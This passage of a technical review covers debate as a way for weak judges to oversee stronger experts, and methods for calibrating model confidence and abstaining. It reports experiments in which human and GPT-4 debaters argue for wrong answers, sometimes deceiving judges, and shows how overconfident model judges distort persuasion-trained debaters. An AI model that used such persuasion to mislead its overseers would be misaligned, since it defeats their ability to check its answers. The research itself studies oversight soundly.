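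*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the questions further, keeping only those that every reader with no time limit had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or so of context. Both gave the judge two options, the right answer and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting, so guessing scores 50%.

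The stories in Michael and colleagues' sample averaged about 6,300 tokens, far too long for the experts to quote in full. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is little help in answering the questions. Before the arguments began, judges put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Without any arguments, Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing, so the wording of some questions probably hinted at the answer.

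### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story. A single adviser had twice as much space. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as a debater and as an adviser.

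Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 scores −0.15 before the deduction, one who gives it 0.5 scores −1, and one who gives it 0.1 scores −3.32. Judges maximise their expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

| Experts | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | ECE | Average score |
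|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| People | Single adviser | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Single adviser | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Debate between human experts raised judges' accuracy by ten points (*p* = 0.04), although the judges saw less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8% without debate). Debate made no such difference with GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers. Human advisers assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

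Overconfidence lowered the judges' scores. In three of the four settings, they would have done better by saying 50% at the start and stopping. With human advisers, they scored −1.24, and the deduction for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of that. Before the deduction, they scored about −1.04, while a judge with the same 74% accuracy who always stated 74% confidence would have scored −0.83. The real judges did worse because they were sometimes very sure of a wrong answer, which sharply lowers a logarithmic score.

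Debate seems to have improved calibration as well as accuracy, but part of the difference in ECE comes from the number of sessions. If confidences near 0.75 were spread evenly over five bins, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.06 with 154 sessions and 0.08 with 96, by chance alone. How calibration varies with confidence is more informative than the ECE. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident with a human adviser. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every setting. In human debates, judgements made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

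### Debates between models, judged by people

Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a single adviser.

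Their Brier scores were also better under debate. These judges were underconfident after debates, even at the top of the range, where Michael and colleagues' judges had been overconfident. The response scale stopped at 95%, which may explain some of this underconfidence. The judges' confidence also helped to identify reliable answers. In debates where the judge asked no questions, keeping only judgements with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, with 94% accuracy.

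Debate doesn't always produce such useful confidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge statements about COVID-19, on which many already held strong views. The judges' Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. The debate score is only slightly better than the 0.250 they would have got by always stating a probability of 50%, and worse than the score of about 0.21 they would have got by always stating 70%, their actual accuracy.

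### The negative result of 2022

Before these positive results, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had found no benefit from debate on QuALITY. Professional writers wrote an argument for each of two answers, then a reply to each argument. Sixteen judges had five minutes for each judgement and could also look at the passage. In the comparison condition, they saw the passage and the writers' quotations without the arguments.

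With a weak incentive to abstain when unsure, judges who read both rounds of arguments got 72.2% of questions right and 20.7% wrong. Without the arguments, they got 74.8% right and 17.5% wrong. A stronger incentive, which made it worth abstaining below 75% confidence, brought the error rates to 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without. The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy under either incentive.

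Michael and colleagues point to three differences in their design: the judge couldn't see the passage, could question the debaters, and could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure. Later experiments suggest that the hidden passage mattered most. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not human judges could ask questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that a model judge did as well after one round as after two. Both studies used AI debaters, which may be worse than people at answering questions and exposing lies.

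The quotations may also explain the null result. Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4 Turbo judge was more accurate when it read only the debaters' quotations than when it also read their arguments. Parrish and colleagues' comparison group already had the quotations and the passage, so the arguments could add little information. Their study is good evidence that arguments don't help someone who can consult the text, but it doesn't show whether they help someone who can't.

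### Model judges in 2024

Khan and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It was right 76% of the time with a debate, 54% with a single adviser and 48% with only the question and the two answers. They measured its confidence by letter scoring. GPT-4 Turbo was consistently overconfident on the same transcripts that had left people underconfident. With a single adviser, its accuracy was low even on its most confident judgements.

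It also sometimes reversed its decision when the two answers swapped places, while remaining more than 98% confident. Khan and colleagues expected the base version of GPT-4 to be better calibrated, but its letter bias was so strong that it always chose A.

Arnesen and colleagues wanted to train debaters on a judge's probabilities, so they needed a well-calibrated judge. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to write a probability for each answer, the numbers were overconfident and clustered near 0 and 1. It also agreed with a single adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. So they trained it further on the human judgements from the two earlier studies. The trained judge learned to write its confidence as text, but the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names were better calibrated than the numbers it wrote. Its accuracy and calibration both improved on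 transcripts held back from training.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B to win debates before this judge. The training rewarded only persuasion, but it still raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% after reading a single adviser's case. When it saw two advisers' cases side by side, with neither replying to the other, it was right 75% of the time. Most of debate's advantage over a single adviser therefore came from giving the judge evidence for both answers, and little came from rebuttal.

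### How an overconfident judge distorts training

In Arnesen and colleagues' method, the debater writes two alternative speeches for the same side. The reward *r* for each is the probability that the judge gives to that side at the end of the debate. Training then moves the debater towards preferring the first speech with probability

*P*(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−7(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

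where 7 is the setting they used for debates. Equal rewards give 0.5, which teaches the debater nothing about which speech is better.

Suppose one judge is calibrated and another is extremely overconfident because its probabilities are the first judge's raised to the tenth power and rescaled to sum to 1.

| Speeches compared | Calibrated judge: rewards | Preference | Overconfident judge: rewards | Preference |
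|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clearly better | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 and 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Almost equally good | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.93 |

The two judges pick the same answers, but a debater trained on the overconfident judge's rewards learns almost nothing from the large improvement and a great deal from a difference that may be noise.

Overconfidence can even reverse which of two opening speeches earns the higher reward. An opening speech can lead to different endings, so its reward is an average over two sampled continuations. Suppose the calibrated judge gives 0.55 after both continuations of speech X, and 0.45 and 0.75 after those of speech Y. Speech Y has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55. The overconfident judge instead gives 0.88 both times for X, and 0.12 and 1.00 for Y. Speech X now has the higher average, 0.88 against 0.56, so training pushes the debater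 towards the weaker opening.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, so we can't infer from its overconfidence how a current judge would behave. Newer work with hidden passages has mostly studied the debaters. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, ran QuALITY debates with Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They rewrote the debaters' instructions over 20 generations, keeping those that won most often. In one run with the smallest model, the persuasiveness of the instructions had a correlation of 0.89 with how often the judge chose the right answer.

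Their method of picking a winner is also sensitive to overconfidence. Two debaters meet four times on each question, swapping sides and speaking order, and the debater with the higher total of the judge's log-probabilities wins. If the judge gives a debater 0.9 in three meetings and 0.0001 in the fourth, the debater's total is −9.5 and the opponent's is −6.9. One extreme probability makes the opponent the winner despite losing three of the four meetings. If the probabilities were averaged instead, the first debater would win by 0.68 to 0.32.

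Other recent studies do not hide a passage from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, the judge sees the whole problem and a proposed answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Those models knew most of the answers before the debate, so they had less to learn from it than they would from a debate about a story they had not seen.

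The people in that study were also less reliable when confident than Khan and colleagues' judges. They were at least 85% confident in about 28% of their judgements, but only 75% of those were right. A confidence threshold that works for one group of judges and questions may therefore fail for another.

Anyone repeating the QuALITY experiments with a current model as judge also has to check that the passage is really hidden. Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that the Gutenberg stories were probably in GPT-4's training data. A judge that remembers a story can ignore the debate, and its confidence then reflects its memory. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes runs without the article and with the full text, which help to detect this. Khan and colleagues used the same two figures to express the benefit of debate:

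share of gap recovered = (accuracy after debate − accuracy without text) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy without text)

GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.5% with the full story and 76% after debate, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between its scores without and with the story. If a newer judge scored 85% without the story, the gap would be too small for the experiment to show much about debate.

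## Correcting the probabilities and deciding when to abstain

An evaluator who has the answer key can adjust a model's option probabilities to match its success rate more closely. The adjusted probabilities can then help the evaluator decide which answers to accept and which to leave to a person. Both steps rely on questions with known answers, and both can go wrong when later questions include less of the passage than those did.

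### Temperature scaling

The usual correction raises every option probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to 1:

*q<sub>i</sub>*(*T*) = *q<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / (*q*<sub>1</sub><sup>1/*T*</sup> + *q*<sub>2</sub><sup>1/*T*</sup> + … + *q<sub>k</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup>)

*T* is the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. At a temperature of 2, the formula takes square roots, so 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 become about 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07. The first option is still the model's answer, so accuracy doesn't change.

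Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, describe the standard way to choose the temperature *T*, which is to take questions with known answers and find the value that gives the correct options the highest average log-probability. Raising *T* reduces the penalty for confident mistakes but also lowers the score for confident correct answers, and the best value balances the two.

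Temperature scaling does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. It can change which of two questions has the more confident answer when each has four options, but not when each has two. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.58, 0.42, 0 and 0, and another has 0.62 and three of about 0.127. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.54 and 0.42, so the order reverses. AUROC can therefore rise or fall slightly with four options.

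Temperature scaling can't lower confidence below an even split, which is 0.25 with four options, and it can't repair a collapse onto one letter. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* explains that a collapse can't be repaired because the remaining differences between the options are mostly noise.

### Why one temperature fails when the text varies

Suppose a model gives the probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on every question, whether it has the full passage or half of it. It is right 80% of the time with full passages and 60% with half-passages.

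| Temperature | Confidence | Error with full passages | Error with half-passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.90 | 10 points too high | 30 points too high |
| 1.35 | 0.80 | None | 20 points too high |
| 1.75 | 0.70 | 10 points too low | 10 points too high |
| 2.3 | 0.60 | 20 points too low | None |

A temperature that suits full passages leaves the model overconfident on half-passages, and one that suits half-passages makes it underconfident on full ones. Choosing the temperature on a mix of the two gives a value that is too low for half-passages and too high for full ones.

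This assumes that the model's confidence doesn't change when text is missing. If confidence fell by the right amount without any correction, one temperature could work for both conditions. The error can also be underconfidence, as it was for some of the models Li and colleagues tested on partial evidence.

To fit a separate temperature for each condition, the evaluator needs labelled questions whose passages were cut in the same way as those the model will be given. The system must also identify the condition of each new question. It can use a token count to detect that software dropped half the passage, but not to tell whether that half contained the deciding sentence. In the earlier half-passage example, the best temperature would replace the constant 0.9 with a constant 0.64, which is right only on average.

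Another option is to reweight the labelled questions to resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this requires the relation between input and right answer to stay the same, and the labelled data to cover every kind of input that will occur. For example, if all the labelled questions have full passages, reweighting cannot show how well the model does with half a passage.

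A correction can work much better on some datasets than on others. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search Wikipedia several times, answer a question and then write a confidence score. For a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained to answer this way, temperature scaling cut the average ECE over eight datasets from 0.518 to 0.151. After scaling, the ECE was 0.019 on TriviaQA but 0.396 on MuSiQue's multi-paragraph questions.

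The likely reason is that the correction pushed most confidence scores to about 0.5. On seven of the eight datasets, the remaining ECE was within 0.015 of the distance between accuracy and 0.5. The model was right on only 10.6% of MuSiQue questions, so a confidence of 0.5 was far too high. Average AUROC fell from 0.552 to 0.538, so the corrected scores were no better at identifying wrong answers. These were written scores, but option probabilities would have a similar problem on a test where the model did worse than an even split.

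*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found a milder version of the problem with Mistral 7B. When the data differed from the calibration data, temperature scaling removed only part of the overconfidence. The model's most confident answers were still right less often than their probabilities implied.

### Corrections that need no labelled answers

New questions, unlike those on a reading test, usually come without an answer key. DACA, a 2025 method from Luo and colleagues, instead uses the base model, which is usually better calibrated than the tuned model. It chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

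DACA uses only the questions on which both models choose the same option, because when they disagree, the base model's confidence applies to a different answer. Suppose the tuned model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on a BoolQ question and the base model gives it 0.4. No temperature can lower the tuned model's probability for "yes" below 0.5, so fitting the temperature to this question would raise it without limit. Enough such questions would leave the tuned model underconfident.

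On MMLU, DACA reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.098 for a temperature fitted with labels. The reference model can come from another company. Using the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 0.212 to 0.070.

DACA discards every question on which the models disagree. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, developed a successor, Dual-Align, that keeps them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and it is possible to read provisional option probabilities from each one. Dual-Align works as follows:

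1. For each question, find the layer where the difference between the two models' option probabilities grows most sharply.
2. From that layer on, measure how evenly the score of each model's chosen answer is spread over the layers, using entropy. In the tuned model, very low entropy tends to accompany extreme confidence.
3. Choose one temperature that brings the tuned model closer to the base model in both this entropy and its final probabilities. The entropy counts for more on questions where the models diverge sharply.

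The table gives ECE on MMLU for the instruction-tuned versions of three models.

| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align came close to the labelled correction for all three, but it needs access to the layers of both models, which commercial interfaces don't provide. Both methods also produce a single temperature, so they have the same problem with passages of varying completeness. An evaluator could easily refit them on unlabelled half-passages. Refitting would help only if the base model is calibrated on half-passages, and the MMLU and MedMCQA results can't show whether it is, because those questions have no passages.

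Agreement between a model's own answers can also stand in for labels. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested such a method on languages it had not been calibrated on and found an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A variant that relied on token probabilities worked well on the original data but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when moved between sets of maths problems, so a correction made without labels still needs to be checked on new material.

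### AnyJev: bias correction followed by a temperature

The decision model Jev returns option probabilities that are often well calibrated, but its developer has not published its weights. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that gets similar output from ordinary instruction-tuned models. AnyJev runs the model on each question with the options in every rotated order and averages the log-probabilities. It can also divide out part of the model's preference for certain labels. It then applies a temperature fitted on 100 to 500 labelled examples of the same question.

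In the main tests, models had to sort bank customers' requests into 20 types, assign messages to 20 newsgroups, and detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to manipulate a model. The figures are averages over 11 models for the first two tasks and eight for the third.

| | Bank requests | Newsgroups | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, uncorrected | 66.5% | 60.9% | 72.0% |
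| Accuracy, rotations and label correction | 75.2% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| ECE, uncorrected | 0.251 | 0.276 | 0.202 |
| ECE, rotations and label correction | 0.223 | 0.285 | 0.170 |
| ECE, temperature added | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.095 |

The bias corrections improved accuracy, and the temperature produced most of the improvement in calibration. An evaluator who corrects only for letter and position bias should therefore not expect trustworthy probabilities.

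The accuracy gains may be smaller on a reading test with four options. On 213 questions from JevBench, which have two to six options each, the rotations had no measurable effect on accuracy. On a separate set of 46,320 decisions, the label correction lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0%.

On JevBench, the temperature reduced ECE for seven of eight models. For the eighth, Granite 3.3 8B, ECE rose from 0.270 to 0.301, though the increase could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that one temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. They fitted the temperature on a mixture of easy and hard questions, and warn that a temperature fitted on one difficulty level would be wrong for the others. Qwen3-8B got all the easy questions right and 52% of the hardest. Changing from full passages to fragments could cause a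 similar drop in accuracy, and a temperature fitted on full passages could then be wrong for fragments.

### Setting the abstention threshold

Once the probabilities are reasonably calibrated, the costs of the possible outcomes determine when the model should answer. Let a right answer be worth *a*, a wrong answer cost *b*, and an abstention be worth *g*, which is negative if abstaining has a cost. Answering has the higher expected value when

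*p* > (*b* + *g*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a wrong answer takes ten minutes to put right, a person needs two minutes to answer a question the model has passed on, and a right answer costs nothing. The threshold is (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8. The ferry item, at 0.72, should go to a person, because answering has an expected cost of 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 minutes.

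The table shows the 0.8 threshold applied to 100 questions from the half-passage example, 50 with the deciding sentence (95% accuracy) and 50 without it (33%).

| Stated confidence | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 100 | 36 | 358 minutes |
| 0.64 every time | 0 | 0 | 200 minutes |
| 0.95 with the deciding sentence, 0.33 without it | 50 | 2.5 | 125 minutes |

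Lowering every confidence to 0.64 saves time because the system then stops answering questions entirely. Confidence that varies with the evidence saves more time, but adjusting the temperature can't produce it.

A developer can also tell the model the payoffs and let it decide whether to answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which implies a threshold of 0.7. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and gave principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the researchers asked for a best guess to check whether the model had withheld mostly wrong answers.

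On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions and got 64.5% of those right. Under the stated payoffs, it earned 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by never answering. It would have earned 0.37 by answering the same number of questions but choosing those with the highest stated confidence. The prompt did better than this kind of selection with the other two models tested, but the GPT-5 mini result shows that a model told the payoffs may not apply the threshold they imply, which a system with usable option probabilities can apply directly.

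If the probabilities are poorly calibrated but rank answers well, the evaluator can try different thresholds on labelled questions and keep the one that best balances wrong answers against abstentions. The error rate on those questions will look slightly too low, so the evaluator should check it on a second labelled set. Zhang and colleagues did this when deciding how many option orders AnyJev needs to read, using a third of their data to choose a threshold and the rest to test it. By their calculation, one failure in *n* cases supports 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 4.7/*n*. Showing that an abstention rule keeps errors under 5% would therefore take about 95 accepted answers with no more than one wrong.

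The share of questions a system can answer at a given error rate varies widely between models. On the bank requests, Granite 3.3 8B could answer 3% of the questions before its error rate passed 5%. All of AnyJev's corrections together raised this to 52%. They raised the share for Qwen 2.5 7B only from 18% to 22%, and on the newsgroup task they lowered it from 56% to 41% for Qwen3-32B.

A threshold chosen on one dataset can fail badly on another. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a detector to judge whether a video model had seen enough of a video to answer. On a new benchmark, the original threshold gave 14% accuracy, while one chosen for that benchmark gave 87%. Choosing the new threshold requires labelled examples from that benchmark. When nothing relevant had changed, recalibrating with labels slightly reduced accuracy.

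### Returning a set of options

A system that is unsure can also return several options instead of one or none. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the right answer at a specified rate, such as 90%. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure:

1. Set aside *n* calibration questions with known answers.
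2. For each one, compute a score that is high when the model did badly. The simplest is 1 minus the probability of the right option.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% target, take the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For each new question, return every option whose score, calculated in the same way, is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.88, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 0.12. For the ferry item, it returns "At two" (0.72) and "At noon" (0.16). With fewer than nine calibration questions, the position in step 3 is greater than the number of scores, so the system has to return all the options.

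Ye and colleagues applied this to the COSMOS QA reading test. They added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to the four original options and scored the letters. They used 5,000 questions for calibration and 5,000 for testing, with a target of 90%.

| Model | Accuracy | Sets containing the right answer | Average options per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 91.5% | 95.2% | 1.74 |
| Yi 6B | 86.0% | 94.1% | 1.92 |
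| Mistral 7B | 81.9% | 92.9% | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.2% | 93.2% | 2.24 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.0% | 90.0% | 3.60 |

Falcon 7B met the target while guessing, because its sets were so large. Sets are therefore useful only if they are small. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that more accurate models reach the same target with smaller sets. The same pattern generally holds here, but Mistral 7B was less accurate than Yi 6B and still had smaller sets.

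Set size also depends on the scoring rule. Qwen 14B's first choice was right 91.5% of the time, so returning only that option would have met the 90% target. Its sets were larger partly because the figures average results from two scoring rules, the simple score and one that adds up the probabilities of all options from the most likely down to the right one. The second rule tends to produce larger sets.

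The 90% applies to all questions together, so sets with one option can be right less often. When Ye and colleagues grouped InternLM 7B's MMLU answers by set size, the single-option sets were right 80% of the time under the simple score. A system that answers whenever the set contains one option needs a separate check of its error rate on those answers.

Sets can also serve as an intermediate step. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) removes the options outside the set and asks the model the question again with only the remaining options. If the first step removes the right answer, the second can't recover it.

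### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires the calibration and test questions to be interchangeable, as when one dataset is split at random. The model must also produce its probabilities the same way for both. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and models the same and changed only the temperature, the numerical precision, or both. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, sets with a 90% target contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration and testing used the same settings. When the settings differed, the sets contained it 63.9% of the time on average, and 50.8% on average for the worst mismatches.

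For the ferry item, for example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the top two probabilities from 0.72 and 0.16 to 0.94 and 0.05. A cut-off of 0.12 chosen at a temperature of 1 would then leave only one option in the set. An evaluator who uses both temperature scaling and conformal prediction should therefore set the temperature before choosing the cut-off.

Changing the text in the prompt can break the guarantee too. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), adding unanimous wrong answers from other models to the prompt reduced the hit rate from 90.0% to 73.9%. Shortening the passage can have a similar effect. If the ferry passage ends just after mentioning noon and the model gives "At noon" 0.95, a cut-off chosen on full passages leaves "At two" out of the set.

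Including incomplete passages in the calibration data restores the average but can hide a large difference between complete and incomplete passages. If the sets contain the right answer 98% of the time when the passage includes the deciding sentence and 82% of the time when it doesn't, a test with equal numbers of each still averages 90%.

In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for numerical predictions from incomplete data. They proved that the guarantee holds on average, whatever the reason for the missing values, if the same process produces the calibration and test data. But in a simulation with three variables, the hit rate depended on which variables were missing as well as how many, and it fell far below the target when the most informative one was missing.

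Their remedy is to hide the variables in the calibration data that are missing from the new case, then recompute the threshold. For a reading test, this would mean cutting every calibration passage by the same rule as the new passage, such as keeping only the first 500 tokens. The version that matches the missing values exactly assumes that which values are missing does not depend on the data. A fixed length limit may come close to meeting this assumption, but it fails when a debater picks excerpts to support one answer.

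Even if the calibration passages match the cutting rule exactly, the calibrated probabilities are correct only on average over all passages cut that way, including those that kept the deciding sentence. Calibrating separately for every combination of missing sentences soon becomes impossible, since ten sentences have 1,024 combinations. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) addresses the same problem for numerical data, but its guarantee for each combination of missing values is approximate.

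When a system can't tell which condition applies, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating in each one and using the most lenient threshold. This keeps the hit rate at or above the target in all the conditions tested, but makes the sets larger. If full passages require a probability cut-off of 0.12 and half-passages one of 0.05, the system uses 0.05 for both. For the full ferry passage, it would then return "At nine", "At two" and "At noon", although the passage rules out two of them.
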